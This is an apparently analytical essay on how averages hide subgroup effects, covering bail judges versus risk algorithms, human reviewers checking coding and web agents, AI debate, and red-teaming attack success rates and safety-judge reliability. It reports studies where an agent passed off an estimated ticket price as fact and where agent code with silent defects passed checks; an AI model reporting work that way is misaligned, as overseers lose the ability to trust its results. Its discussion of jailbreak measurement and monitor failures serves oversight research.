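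The evidence that most judges do no better than chance is much weaker than the evidence that most do worse than the algorithm. Releasing defendants at random would produce the average misconduct rate for all defendants, an estimated 14.7%, and 69% of judges did worse than that. But this share ranges from 41% to 92% depending on how the researchers drew the lines and adjusted for shifts. It is 14% for defendants charged with felonies, the more serious crimes, and 80% for the rest. The share of judges who do worse than the algorithm is at least 74% in all of these analyses.

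The researchers also point out that releasing everyone would have given a misconduct rate of 14.7%, lower than the judges' 15.9%. Because the judges' rate covers only the defendants they released, the number of misconduct cases would still have risen, from about 13.2 to 14.7 per 100 defendants, with 17 more people released. These figures imply that only about 9% of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct, well below the rate among those the judges released. But the 14.7% is uncertain enough that the 9% could be anything from zero to about 20%.

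### What the stronger judges did differently

The stronger judges did not override the algorithm significantly more or less often than the weaker ones. Experience, sex, race, political party, a law degree and a past career as a prosecutor didn't predict performance either. Former police officers did worse, by about 2.5 points of misconduct, and this result would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for the nine characteristics the researchers tested.

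To find the source of the difference, Angelova and colleagues trained a model to predict each group's decisions from the algorithm's own inputs. If the judges had decided as the model predicted, both groups would have done slightly worse than the algorithm. The stronger judges' actual decisions were 1.7 points better than the predicted ones, and the weaker judges' were 2.8 points worse. The stronger judges therefore seem to have used information that the algorithm lacks, while the weaker ones mostly added noise.

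Some of the noise is easy to recognise. An out-of-state address is a weak predictor of risk, yet it made weaker judges 9 percentage points less likely to release someone, compared with 3 points for stronger judges. Weaker judges also set money bail more often, which makes release depend partly on what the defendant can afford. After a hearing for someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, weaker judges' release rate for unrelated defendants was 5.6 points lower over the next four shifts. Stronger judges did not react, though the difference between the groups falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.064).

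The stronger judges' advantage may not come only from better prediction. These judges ordered drug or alcohol treatment 9 points more often and supervision 13 points more often. If those conditions prevent misconduct, part of the advantage comes from the conditions rather than from the choice of whom to release, and an algorithm that only ranks defendants could not reproduce that part.

Angelova and colleagues also report that the more accurate judges were fairer, meaning they had a smaller gap between their release rates for white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to offend. About a third of judges had a smaller gap than the algorithm, and these judges were more likely to be in the more accurate group. But the relationship disappears when the researchers use each judge's difference from the algorithm instead of the two groups, so the evidence on fairness is weaker than the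 evidence on accuracy.

### The opposite verdict from Dane County

Using data from the Dane County trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. In Dane County, a judge chooses between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets the defendant go home without paying. The algorithm, the Public Safety Assessment, uses age and nine facts about criminal history to score three risks: missing court, a new crime and a new violent crime. A formula turns the scores into a recommendation, which the judge saw in a random half of cases.

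Randomisation avoids the selective labels problem for one comparison, between the judge's decisions with and without the recommendation. The share of defendants who would not offend under a bond is the same, on average, whether or not the judge sees the recommendation. Each of these defendants gets either a bond, which is correct, or cash bail, which is unnecessary. The court's records show the correct bonds, so if seeing the recommendation reduces them by 3 percentage points, it must increase unnecessary bail by 3 points. The recommendation made no significant difference to either kind of error, overall or among white, non-white, male or female defendants.

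The algorithm never decided alone, so its errors can only be bounded. Consider the 943 cases that the judge decided without seeing the recommendation. The judge and the algorithm agreed on 659, which therefore cannot separate them. In 195 cases, the algorithm recommended cash bail but the judge gave a bond, so the outcome under a bond is on record. In the other 89, the judge set cash bail against the algorithm's recommendation, and the outcome under a bond is unknown. Suppose, for illustration, that 49 of the 195 defendants committed a new crime and 146 did not. The algorithm's errors minus the judge's would then be:

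| Type of error | If none of the 89 would offend | If all 89 would offend |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary cash bail | +57 | +146 |
| Bond for someone who offends | −49 | +40 |
| All errors | +8 | +186 |

Whatever the 89 would have done, the algorithm imposes more unnecessary bail. Whether it misses more offenders remains open.

The real bounds, which also use the cases where the judge saw the recommendation, follow the same pattern. The algorithm alone would have imposed significantly more unnecessary cash bail than the judge alone, with generally no significant difference in missed offenders. The results were similar for a judge who had seen the recommendation, so human oversight reduced unnecessary bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked Llama 3, an open-source language model, to decide the same cases from the same facts, and it too was harsher than the judge.

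For new crimes, the excess of unnecessary bail was statistically significant among non-white and male defendants but not among white or female ones. Without an interaction test, this does not establish that the excess differed between the groups. Only about a fifth of the defendants were women, so an effect among them would have been hard to detect.

### Why the verdicts differ

The most likely explanation is the cut-off each algorithm used. The Dane County algorithm recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge set it in 25%. A judge who ranked defendants exactly as the algorithm does but stopped at 25% would impose less unnecessary bail by the Dane County measure. The same judge would only equal the algorithm by the measure that Angelova and colleagues used, because at the same release rate both would release the same people. The Dane County result may therefore reflect a strict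 cut-off rather than poor predictions.

An analyst could check this without a new trial, because the method works for any rule that can be applied to every case. They could test the same risk scores with a cut-off that gives cash bail to only 25% of defendants. If the judge still made fewer errors, the two studies' findings about human judgement would really conflict.

The cut-off also explains why the relative weight of the two errors matters in one study but not in the other. At equal release rates, a worse ranking produces more errors of both kinds. A stricter decision-maker typically misses fewer offenders but imposes more unnecessary bail, so the comparison depends on how bad each error is considered to be. In Dane County, the data show the judge doing better than the algorithm if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a new crime by someone on a bond. For missed court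 dates, the threshold is 1.63, according to Ben-Michael and colleagues in an earlier version of the paper, and for new violent crimes it is 0.35. Below these values the data are inconclusive, and they don't show the algorithm doing better at any value the researchers tried.

Differences in the outcome measured probably don't explain the disagreement. When Angelova and colleagues counted only missed court dates, 76% of judges did worse than the algorithm. The figure was 89% for new arrests, 94% for new arrests for violent offences, and 91% when they weighted each offence by its cost to society.

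The quality of the algorithms may matter more, since a better algorithm is harder for a judge to beat. The mid-Atlantic city developed its own tool and tested it on its own defendants. When the researchers replaced the city's points system with a machine-learning model that used the same inputs, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm rose from 90% to 95%.

The judges may also differ. Ben-Michael and colleagues did not compare judges with one another, so Dane County may have had a judge like the best few in the mid-Atlantic city. Their interim data also cover only about 40% of the cases in the trial.

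### Could a court choose its overseers?

A court that wanted to rely on its best judges would have to identify them from their records, because their CVs are little help. Records accumulate slowly. Suppose a judge has released 500 defendants, about as many as the average judge released in the three and a half years of data, and those defendants' misconduct rate was 3 points below the algorithm's. The standard error is about 1.6 points. If 10% of judges truly beat the algorithm and the average judge is 2.4 points worse, the true differences have a standard deviation of about 1.9 points. Shrinking the judge's result towards the average then gives an estimated advantage of only about 0.7 points and a roughly 70% chance that the judge is better than the algorithm at all.

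Keeping the better judges' discretion would also have gained the city surprisingly little. Suppose it had made the 43 weaker judges follow the algorithm's ranking at their usual release rates and left the other 19 alone. Relative to the algorithm deciding everything, misconduct would have changed by

0.21 × (−1.5) = −0.3 points.

Nearly all the improvement on the actual +2.4 comes from restricting the weaker judges. The extra 0.3 is probably too high, given how the researchers formed the groups. The machine-learning model would have reduced misconduct by about 0.4 points without anyone needing to identify the stronger judges. Sending every case to the 19 judges would do more, but only if they could judge as well with nearly five times the work.

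Unlike the change assumed in this calculation, a ban on overrides would impose the algorithm's cut-off as well as its ranking. In Dane County, that would raise the use of cash bail from 25% to 36% of cases. How to weigh detaining more people against preventing more crime is a political choice, and a court can make it separately from deciding whether judges or the algorithm should rank the defendants.

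Courts can also influence judges without a ban. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright) used a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in some bail cases but not others, and found that a recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. This may be because judges who follow official advice have less to fear if the defendant offends. Advice had less influence in Dane County, where it changed few decisions.

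Another option is to show judges the algorithm's recommendation only in some cases, but the gains in Dane County were small. Ben-Michael and colleagues searched for the combinations of risk scores for which the judge should see the recommendation. The best rule showed it only for defendants with high scores and a warning of violence, and it prevented about one wrong decision per 100 cases.

Training is attractive because it might help the 90% rather than exclude them. In a survey that 28 of the mid-Atlantic judges answered, stronger judges put more weight on mental health, addiction and money when setting bail, and less on race, than weaker judges did. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges to ignore race and consider whether a defendant can afford the bail, and giving them regular feedback on released defendants who offend. But the study only observed judges' habits, so nobody knows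 whether weaker judges would improve if they adopted those of stronger judges. The city's rota would make this easy to test. The city could train a random half of its judges, then compare misconduct rates among the defendants released by trained and untrained judges, at equal release rates.

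## What do averages hide when people check language models and coding agents?

Researchers who study how people check AI-written text and code can avoid the missing outcomes that complicate research on bail. They can plant errors, or use questions with known answers, and count how often people get the right result. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, did this with 36 programmers. Each used a coding agent to write six short Python functions, for a total of 216 tasks.

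For each programmer, the agent produced two correct functions, two with a silent defect and two that failed visibly. The programmers had to run automatic checks before handing over each function. The checks covered only basic functionality, as the instructions explained, so code with a silent defect passed. Code that failed visibly did not pass, and a comment pointed to the problem.

In one task, the function had to add up members' charges and subtract their refunds, but a silent defect made it ignore the refunds. A programmer could expose the defect by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should total zero.

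### How often did programmers fix silent defects?

Without a reviewer, every silent defect would have gone into use, since the code had passed the checks. The programmers fixed 28 of the 71 for which results exist, or 39%. That average covers very different rates:

| Silent defects | Share fixed |
|---|---|
| First round of tasks | 27.8% (10 of 36) |
| Second round of tasks | 51.4% (18 of 35) |
| Hardest task (merging class times) | 8% (1 of 12) |
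| Easiest task (refunds) | 75% (9 of 12) |
| Beginners (6 people) | 16.7% |
| Intermediate programmers (23 people) | 39.1% |
| Advanced programmers (7 people) | 57.1% |

The differences between tasks matter most, and chance alone is unlikely to explain them (p ≈ 0.02 in a test across all six). The 39% average gives roughly equal weight to six defects that the researchers happened to choose, so a software company can't use it to predict how many defects its own programmers would catch.

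The improvement between rounds is also fairly convincing, with a p-value of 0.009 after adjusting for task. The programmers saw their first-round results before the second round, so practice, feedback and suspicion could all have contributed. One said the results "made me think there might be a trap in the questions".

In both rounds, they went beyond the compulsory checks on about 91% of the silent-defect tasks, so a manager who only counted reviews would have seen no change. But the share of tasks on which they produced evidence that could expose the defect rose from 42% to 57%, and the share on which they recognised it rose from 31% to 54%.

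The evidence on proficiency is weaker. Its p-value is 0.041, but Dissanayake and colleagues also tested gender and experience with AI agents, and a Bonferroni correction for three tests would require a p-value below 0.017. Neither of the other two factors predicted success. Skill probably makes some difference, but six beginners and seven advanced programmers are too few to show how much.

Programmers' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had fixed a silent defect. When they missed one, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. Average confidence for each task stayed between 3.8 and 4.5, even though the share of defects fixed ranged from 8% to 75%. Passing checks may encourage this misplaced confidence, since some of the experienced developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treat test results as a guarantee that code is correct.

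One of the study's smaller results comes close to a Simpson's reversal. The programmers wore glasses that tracked their gaze. Across all the silent-defect tasks, their eyes came to rest less often when they fixed the defect (147 times a minute) than when they missed it (167). But the 16 programmers who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rested their eyes about 7 times a minute more often on the task where they succeeded. The pooled comparison mixed differences between people with differences between tasks. Neither result is strong enough to use for monitoring, because the link between gaze and success was uncertain once the researchers accounted for time on task and other factors.

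### Does a visible failure make people more careful?

Dissanayake and colleagues expected programmers to check the agent's work more closely after seeing it fail. The pooled figures showed no such effect. Programmers fixed 38.9% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure and 40% of those that came after.

The researchers then divided the "after" cases by timing. When the silent defect came immediately after the visible failure, programmers fixed 12 of 24. When a correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. This suggests that a failure makes people more alert but one success is enough to relax them again, an effect that the pooled 40% would hide.

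The claim meets several of the criteria for subgroup findings. The programmers did not choose the order of their tasks, and the researchers had expected the strongest effect immediately after a failure. The researchers also compared the two groups directly, with a p-value of 0.046 in a test that allowed for each programmer contributing more than one task, and 0.020 after adjusting for task difficulty.

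However, the 11 results come from only six people. If they had fixed one more defect, the p-value from a simpler test of the same counts would have risen from about 0.02 to 0.14. The two counts add up to 13 of 35, but 40% would be 14. The paper also tests many other relationships, including 21 measures of typing and cursor movement, so a p-value just below 0.05 is not very surprising.

The pattern doesn't quite fit the explanation either. If vigilance rises after a failure and then fades, the share of defects fixed should return to about 39%, not fall to 9%. Neither group on its own differs significantly from 38.9% (p is about 0.4 for the immediate group and 0.08 for the delayed one). Because the average effect was almost zero, a high result in one group had to come with a low result in the other.

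The pooled comparison is not strong evidence of no effect, because each programmer met the three kinds of code in the same order in both rounds. By the second round, even programmers whose order put the silent defect before the visible failure had already seen a visible failure in the first round. Neither the average nor the breakdown settles the question, and Dissanayake and colleagues call their finding suggestive. A larger experiment could settle it by varying the number of correct tasks between the failure and the defect.

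### A new display that caught no more errors

Programmers can run the code they are checking, but an agent that searches websites and reports an answer is often harder to check because the person has to follow what it did. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, which reports three experiments with 12 people each. The experiments used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system that shows a web agent's steps and screenshots.

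In the first experiment, people used the existing display while the agent worked on several tasks. The final result was wrong in 1 of 9 attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 attempts to list tuna recipes and 10 of 12 attempts to compare the cost of aquarium tickets. The pooled error rate of 52% hides how much the tasks differed. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket, so it estimated it, and only three people noticed.

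The second experiment compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. People recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% of the time with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Several people accepted wrong answers because the process looked reasonable. But each design was tested on different tasks, so errors that were easier to spot might explain part of the gap.

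For the third experiment, the researchers built the list of requirements and assumptions into a new interface and compared it with the original display. Each person judged four answers with each. Overall accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, a difference that could easily be chance. The published averages make it possible to recover the counts behind these percentages:

| Agent's answer | Judged correctly, original display | Judged correctly, new interface |
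|---|---|---|
| Right | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Wrong | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| All | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |

Splitting cases by whether the AI was right is fair here because people reviewed the answers under both conditions, and either display could have done better on the correct or the incorrect answers. The whole gain came from people no longer rejecting two correct answers, and the new interface didn't help them catch any more errors.

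Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also report that people found errors faster with the new interface, in 230 seconds instead of 271. This comparison includes only the errors that people recognised, so it depends on which errors they caught, and the confidence interval for the difference includes zero. Across all answers, the new interface saved about 12 seconds.

More worryingly, people's average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. This estimate is also imprecise and depends on which errors people missed. Even so, a company that tested the interface only on speed and overall accuracy would have seen small improvements in both, and might not have noticed that reviewers had become more confident in their mistakes.

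### Checking a model that is usually right

Recchia and colleagues studied people who knew that an AI was correct most of the time but not always. In their first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, with help from a chatbot. The chatbot had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly.

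People answered 55% of the questions correctly before using the chatbot and 71% afterwards, but the chatbot alone answered 75% correctly. The assistance effect was therefore positive (16 points) and the oversight effect negative (4 points). People correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions the chatbot had got wrong, but their overall accuracy implies that they wrongly answered about 103 of the 576 it had got right. The difference, about 31 of the 768 questions, accounts for the 4-point loss.

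Even the 72 successes overstate people's ability to catch errors, because in 20 of them the chatbot supported the correct answer during the conversation. If people kept succeeding and failing at the same rates, they would only match the accuracy of a chatbot that erred about 32% of the time, and they would reduce the accuracy of a better one.

Half the participants first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers. This made no significant difference to overall accuracy, but those people did better when the chatbot had been wrong (p < 0.001), with no detectable loss when it had been right. The analysis was exploratory, so this pattern is a promising hypothesis rather than a conclusion. It has some support from a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, which Recchia and colleagues describe. In that study, reading both sides helped weaker language models judge a stronger one when the stronger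 one was wrong, but the judges did worse when it was right.

People had much more time in the second experiment. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers read an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then did about 20 minutes of online research. Half also received AI-written suggestions about what to look up. Accuracy was 73% with the suggestions and 74% without. After their research, both groups became more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong.

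The suggestions seemed to do harm in the first wave of participants (72% with them, 74% without, p = 0.027) but not in the second (75% with them, 74% without). The second wave had clearer instructions and a $15 bonus for each correct answer. The evidence that these changes removed the harm is weak, because a rough test of the difference between the waves gives a p-value of about 0.07. The average across both waves is the safer result, and it shows no benefit from the suggestions.

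A good average can also hide confirmation bias. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), teams of experienced players in trivia tournaments gave an answer, saw suggestions from two AI partners and then gave a final answer. The teams generally did better than either people or AI alone, and they missed only 3.9% of the opportunities to benefit from a correct suggestion. But when one AI partner repeated the team's own wrong answer, teams reportedly failed to adopt the other's correct suggestion 64.5% of the time. Teams can see whether the two AI partners disagree before making a final decision, so they could treat disagreement as a reason to reconsider.

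### Where human raters beat a better AI

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked whether people could still improve on an AI that was more accurate overall. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, built an AI rater that searches the web and judges whether a sentence written by Google's Gemini model is accurate. It rated each of 1,918 sentences up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of those ratings that agreed. People rated the same sentences without seeing the AI's verdict, and the researchers took the majority view:

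| AI's confidence | Sentences | AI correct | People correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 or below | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| Above 0.62 | 1,638 | about 92% | about 82% |
| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

Using the people's ratings for the 280 low-confidence sentences and the AI's for the rest gives an accuracy of 89.3%, better than either alone. Someone who saw only the overall figures might replace the people with the AI. Here the breakdown supports dividing the work instead, because the people's lead on the low-confidence sentences is significant (p = 0.006) and the AI's confidence is known before anyone looks at the sentence.

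The size of the gain is less certain, because Jain and colleagues chose the cut-off of 0.62 using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, which tends to exaggerate it. But a range of other cut-offs also beat the AI alone, so the existence of a gain doesn't depend on that choice. Strictly speaking, this isn't an effect of oversight, because people replaced the AI's ratings without reviewing them.

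The researchers then tested nine ways of showing people the AI's work on the low-confidence sentences. Most made no significant difference on average, partly because gains on some sentences offset losses on others. When people saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict, their accuracy rose from 71% to 86% on sentences the AI had judged correctly, but on sentences it had misjudged, they did significantly worse than people working without help.

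Showing only the search results and selected quotations avoided this trade-off. Accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right and from 61.5% to 64.0% where it was wrong, although the second change could be due to chance. The overall improvement had a p-value of 0.023, which would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for nine comparisons.

In a further test with this kind of help, the combined accuracy of people and AI rose to 91.3%. But that figure was compared with people's unassisted ratings from the first wave, and many raters had practised since then. In a later wave, unassisted raters were right 82.7% of the time across all the sentences, up from 75.1%. The quotations no longer helped, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence reduced accuracy. Practice may therefore explain much of the rise to 91.3%, and an average over all the waves would hide that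 the best form of assistance had changed.

### Debate and what judges already believe

Another way to help people check an AI is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge chooses between them. Researchers often compare it with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer, and that answer is wrong half the time.

The benefit of debate has varied with the task. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises two studies from 2024. Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. Kenton and colleagues found that, without hidden information, judges did not consistently do better with debate than by answering directly. Results for each task are therefore more informative than an average.

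The judge's beliefs may matter too. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. They judged whether specific claims were true, before and after a debate or a consultancy session:

| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
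| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points for both mainstream and sceptical judges, so its average describes both groups well. Consultancy's average change of −1.4 points hides a loss of about 7 points for mainstream judges and a gain of 5 for sceptical ones. As a result, mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, compared with 4.7 points for sceptical judges. Rahman and colleagues conclude that debate helped mainstream judges most, but the difference between the groups comes from consultancy.

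Part of the reason seems to be how the judges responded when a consultant argued against their correct answer. Mainstream judges kept that answer 39.5% of the time and sceptical judges 60.9%. If every session were independent, the difference between the groups' changes after consultancy would have a p-value of about 0.03. But the sessions came from only 68 people, so the evidence is weaker than that. It is enough to suspect that consultancy affects accuracy, but not to establish that sceptics benefit from it.

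Carro and colleagues avoided repeated sessions by showing each person only one debate or consultancy. The topics were scientific developments such as quantum computers, and about half the participants began with a false belief about their topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028), while consultancy barely changed it (51.3% to 48.8%).

In this case, the breakdown probably exaggerates the benefit. The group that gained 16 points had started unusually low, so regression to the mean may explain part of its gain. Two other groups also read a debate before discussing it with others, and their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% and from 50.5% to 54.3%. Across all three groups (324 people), accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. That 10-point gain is a better estimate of the effect of one debate than any single group's result.

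With AI judges, the average was less informative. The researchers told Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either a true or a false belief about each topic, then had it judge the debates. Its overall accuracy barely changed, from 52.3% to 50.8%, but debate slightly reinforced whichever belief it started with. Accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when that belief was true and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it was false. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2% when it started with the false belief, but was still wrong about four times in five.

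## What do overall attack success rates and safety scores hide?

AI models also act as judges in safety testing. One common test is red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make an AI system misbehave so that its developer can find weaknesses first. The main result is usually the attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge decides made the system misbehave. A company that adds human review to a chatbot might compare this rate before and after to see whether the review works.

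Each rate is an estimate that depends on which harmful requests the testers sampled, how many attempts they allowed for each request, and who or what judged the responses. If any of these changes between two tests, the rates can differ even when the systems are equally safe.

### When is it fair to compare two rates?

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) gives two conditions that together justify comparing two rates. Conceptual coherence means that the quantities the rates are meant to measure are worth comparing. Measurement validity means that each rate measures its quantity accurately. A drug trial that compared three-year survival on the old drug with two-year survival on the new one would lack conceptual coherence, however many patients it enrolled.

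One of their examples comes from a study by Huang and colleagues, which reported that a new attack method succeeded on 89% of requests and an older one on 31%. For the new method, the researchers collected 392 responses to each request and scored the one that looked most harmful. For the older method, they scored a single response. If a request has a 1% chance of producing a harmful response each time, the chance of at least one in 392 independent attempts is

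1 − 0.99³⁹² = 98%.

The 89% and the 31% therefore answer different questions, and the gap between them does not establish which method is stronger.

Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, an older Meta model, without any attack method. They sent each request 50 times, with settings that made the answers vary widely, and 83% of the requests produced at least one response that the judge counted as a success. An earlier evaluation had reported 31% for the same requests with one response each, and 88% for the best of 17 attack methods with about 50 attempts. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but much of the attacks' apparent strength may have come from the number of attempts.

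An attack success rate based on one attempt per request can also hide how failures are spread across requests. Suppose chatbot A always gives a harmful answer to 10% of requests and never to the rest, while chatbot B has a 10% chance of giving one on each attempt at any request. Both have a 10% success rate with one attempt. If an attacker tries each request 50 times, at least one attempt succeeds for 10% of requests to A and over 99% of requests to B.

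The value of oversight also differs between the two chatbots. If a moderator suspends every account after three attempts, B's rate falls from over 99% to 27%, while A's doesn't change. A test with one attempt per request would not show this benefit.

### A safeguard that seems to backfire

Suppose a company tests its chatbot with 1,000 harmful requests. It then has people check suspicious responses before users see them, and runs a second exercise with 1,000 new requests. The table gives the invented results:

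| Harm category | Successes without review | Successes with review |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 40 of 800 (5%) | 12 of 400 (3%) |
| Harassment | 80 of 200 (40%) | 180 of 600 (30%) |
| All | 120 of 1,000 (12%) | 192 of 1,000 (19.2%) |

Review lowers the rate in both categories, but the overall rate rises because the second exercise drew more requests from the harder category. This is a true Simpson's reversal. With the first exercise's mix of requests, the overall rate with review would have been 8.4%.

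Red-teaming is especially prone to this problem because testers look for weaknesses. If review stops most fraud requests, testers will probably spend more time on harassment. The safeguard then changes the mix of requests, which violates the condition in Pearl's theorem that an action must not change the relative sizes of the groups. The company could avoid this by fixing the number of requests in each category before both exercises.

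A hospital can count its routine and unusual scans, but a set of test requests has no natural mix, so someone has to choose one. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) builds a benchmark, or standard test, from harmful questions that Wikipedia articles can answer. In the full version, 304 of the 987 questions are about explosives, because Wikipedia has a lot of usable material on them. In a balanced version, only 20 of the 346 are. If one model were 10 points worse than another on explosives and equal on everything else, it would score 3.1 points worse on the full version and 0.6 points worse on the balanced one. Neither share reflects how often people ask about explosives or how much harm the answers do.

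Some test requests are not harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests about political activities from a study that had reported success rates above 80% in that category for two OpenAI models. They concluded that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten, while seven were borderline and two were acceptable. A high success rate on such requests may only mean that the chatbot answered reasonable questions.

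### How much depends on the judge?

Even with the same requests and the same number of attempts, the judge's mistakes can create or hide a difference. Let d be the share of harmful responses that the judge detects and f the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags. For one response per request, Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected result as

measured rate = d × true rate + f × (1 − true rate).

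In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply that the judge detects 76% of the first system's harmful responses and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, compared with 90% and 30% for the second system. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal this difference in its errors.

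False alarms matter most when harm is rare. Suppose d is 90%, f is 5% and the true rate is 1%. The measured rate is then 5.9%, and most flagged responses are harmless. If human review halved the true rate to 0.5%, the measured rate would fall only to 5.4%, so a company could easily conclude review had achieved almost nothing.

Researchers often let an automated judge determine what counts as "harmful". *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or relied on whatever their judge measured.

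To find out how much this matters, Wan and colleagues applied eight automated judges to the same responses from two Meta models, Llama 2 and Llama 3. The first author also labelled 1,040 of the responses by hand, half from each model. Two of the automated judges disagreed about which model was more robust:

| Judge | Success rate, Llama 2 | Success rate, Llama 3 | Model that looks more robust |
|---|---|---|---|
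| Person | 4.2% | 5.0% | Little difference |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | Llama 3 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | Llama 2 |

The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 Llama 3 responses that the person counted as harmful, and 14 of those 16 were misinformation, such as fake news. OpenAI Moderation flagged 34 Llama 3 responses that the person did not count as harmful, nearly all of which were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. After a correction for multiple tests, only OpenAI Moderation's difference between the models was still significant. The other six judges scored the models within a point of each other, so a misleading verdict was possible but not typical.

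High agreement between judges is less reassuring when it comes mainly from easy cases. All eight judges gave the same verdict on 928 of the 1,040 responses (89%), but they split on 39 of the 48 that the person counted as harmful. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Reynolds, 2026) found a similar pattern in a pilot with 54 outputs. An AI judge agreed with the author's labels 67% to 98% of the time, depending on the type of label, but it did not match the author on any of the outputs labelled as risky. The pilot had only 18 test items, so it can illustrate the problem but not measure how common it is.

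Judges that only check for refusals can be even less accurate. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested one type of attack on 150 combinations of request and model. The success rate was 96% according to a judge that counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, but 2.7% according to an AI judge that also considered how specific and convincing the answer was. The researchers read 50 of the responses from one model and found that 31 merely restated the request.

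A judge is more likely to raise a false alarm on a request when testers collect more responses to it. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses and the errors are independent, a system that never responds harmfully will still appear to fail on 63% of requests when testers collect 100 responses to each. Nguyen and colleagues gave Llama 2 each of 50 harmful requests 100 times, and the stricter judge counted half of the requests as successes, compared with none when they asked once. Some of the responses were incoherent or irrelevant, so part of that increase may be false alarms.

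### Rewording the judge's instructions

The wording of an AI judge's instructions can matter as much as the choice of judge. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 versions of the instructions for one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, all with the same definition of harm. The judge used each version to grade the same responses, which six models had given to the 400 requests in HarmBench, a widely used benchmark.

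For one model, DeepSeek V3, the judge called between 13.3% and 37.5% of responses harmful, depending on the version of its instructions. Of the two versions that produced these extremes, one told the judge to assess each claim separately and the other asked for a single overall verdict. Among versions that differed only in wording, the rate still ranged from 13.3% to 33.3%. Zhang had no human labels to show which version was most accurate.

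The overall rates also hide that most of the instability came from one category, copyright requests. The rate for these requests varied by 39.6 points between versions, while the rate for every other category varied by 5.4 points or less. Copyright requests make up a quarter of the benchmark, so they alone can move the overall rate by about 10 points, and the overall rate moved by about 12 points on average across the six models. The copyright rate probably varied so much because it is debatable whether, for example, a close paraphrase of a protected text is harmful. A company that doesn't care about copyright could remove those requests and get a much steadier overall rate.

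*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) compared six AI judges on about 350 prompts in six languages and likewise found them less reliable on subjective criteria and on nuanced or regulated kinds of harm. These may also be the cases where a second opinion from a person is most useful, but neither study tested that.

### Safety scores that rise while some cases get worse

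Safety scores for the same system can vary widely between areas. In *SAGE* (2025), 7.0% of all responses broke the safety policy, but the rate ranged from 1.7% for violence in a finance application to 23.6% for sexual content with no particular application. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2026) reports average safety scores of 95.7% on misinformation and 24.3% on privacy and impersonation. Each of its ten areas had 25 prompts, so the areas count equally in the overall score. Contreras ran the tests with a tool made by Aymara, the author's own company.

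These are differences in the level of scores, but to judge a safeguard or an update, a developer needs to know how the score in each area changes. Two recent papers describe their results on such changes as Simpson's paradox. Both results are important, but neither is a true reversal.

Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, trained three models to avoid gender bias and then tested them for other kinds of bias with multiple-choice questions, each about two people. Half of the questions include enough information to answer. The rest are ambiguous, so the right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model that names one of the people is guessing, perhaps from a stereotype.

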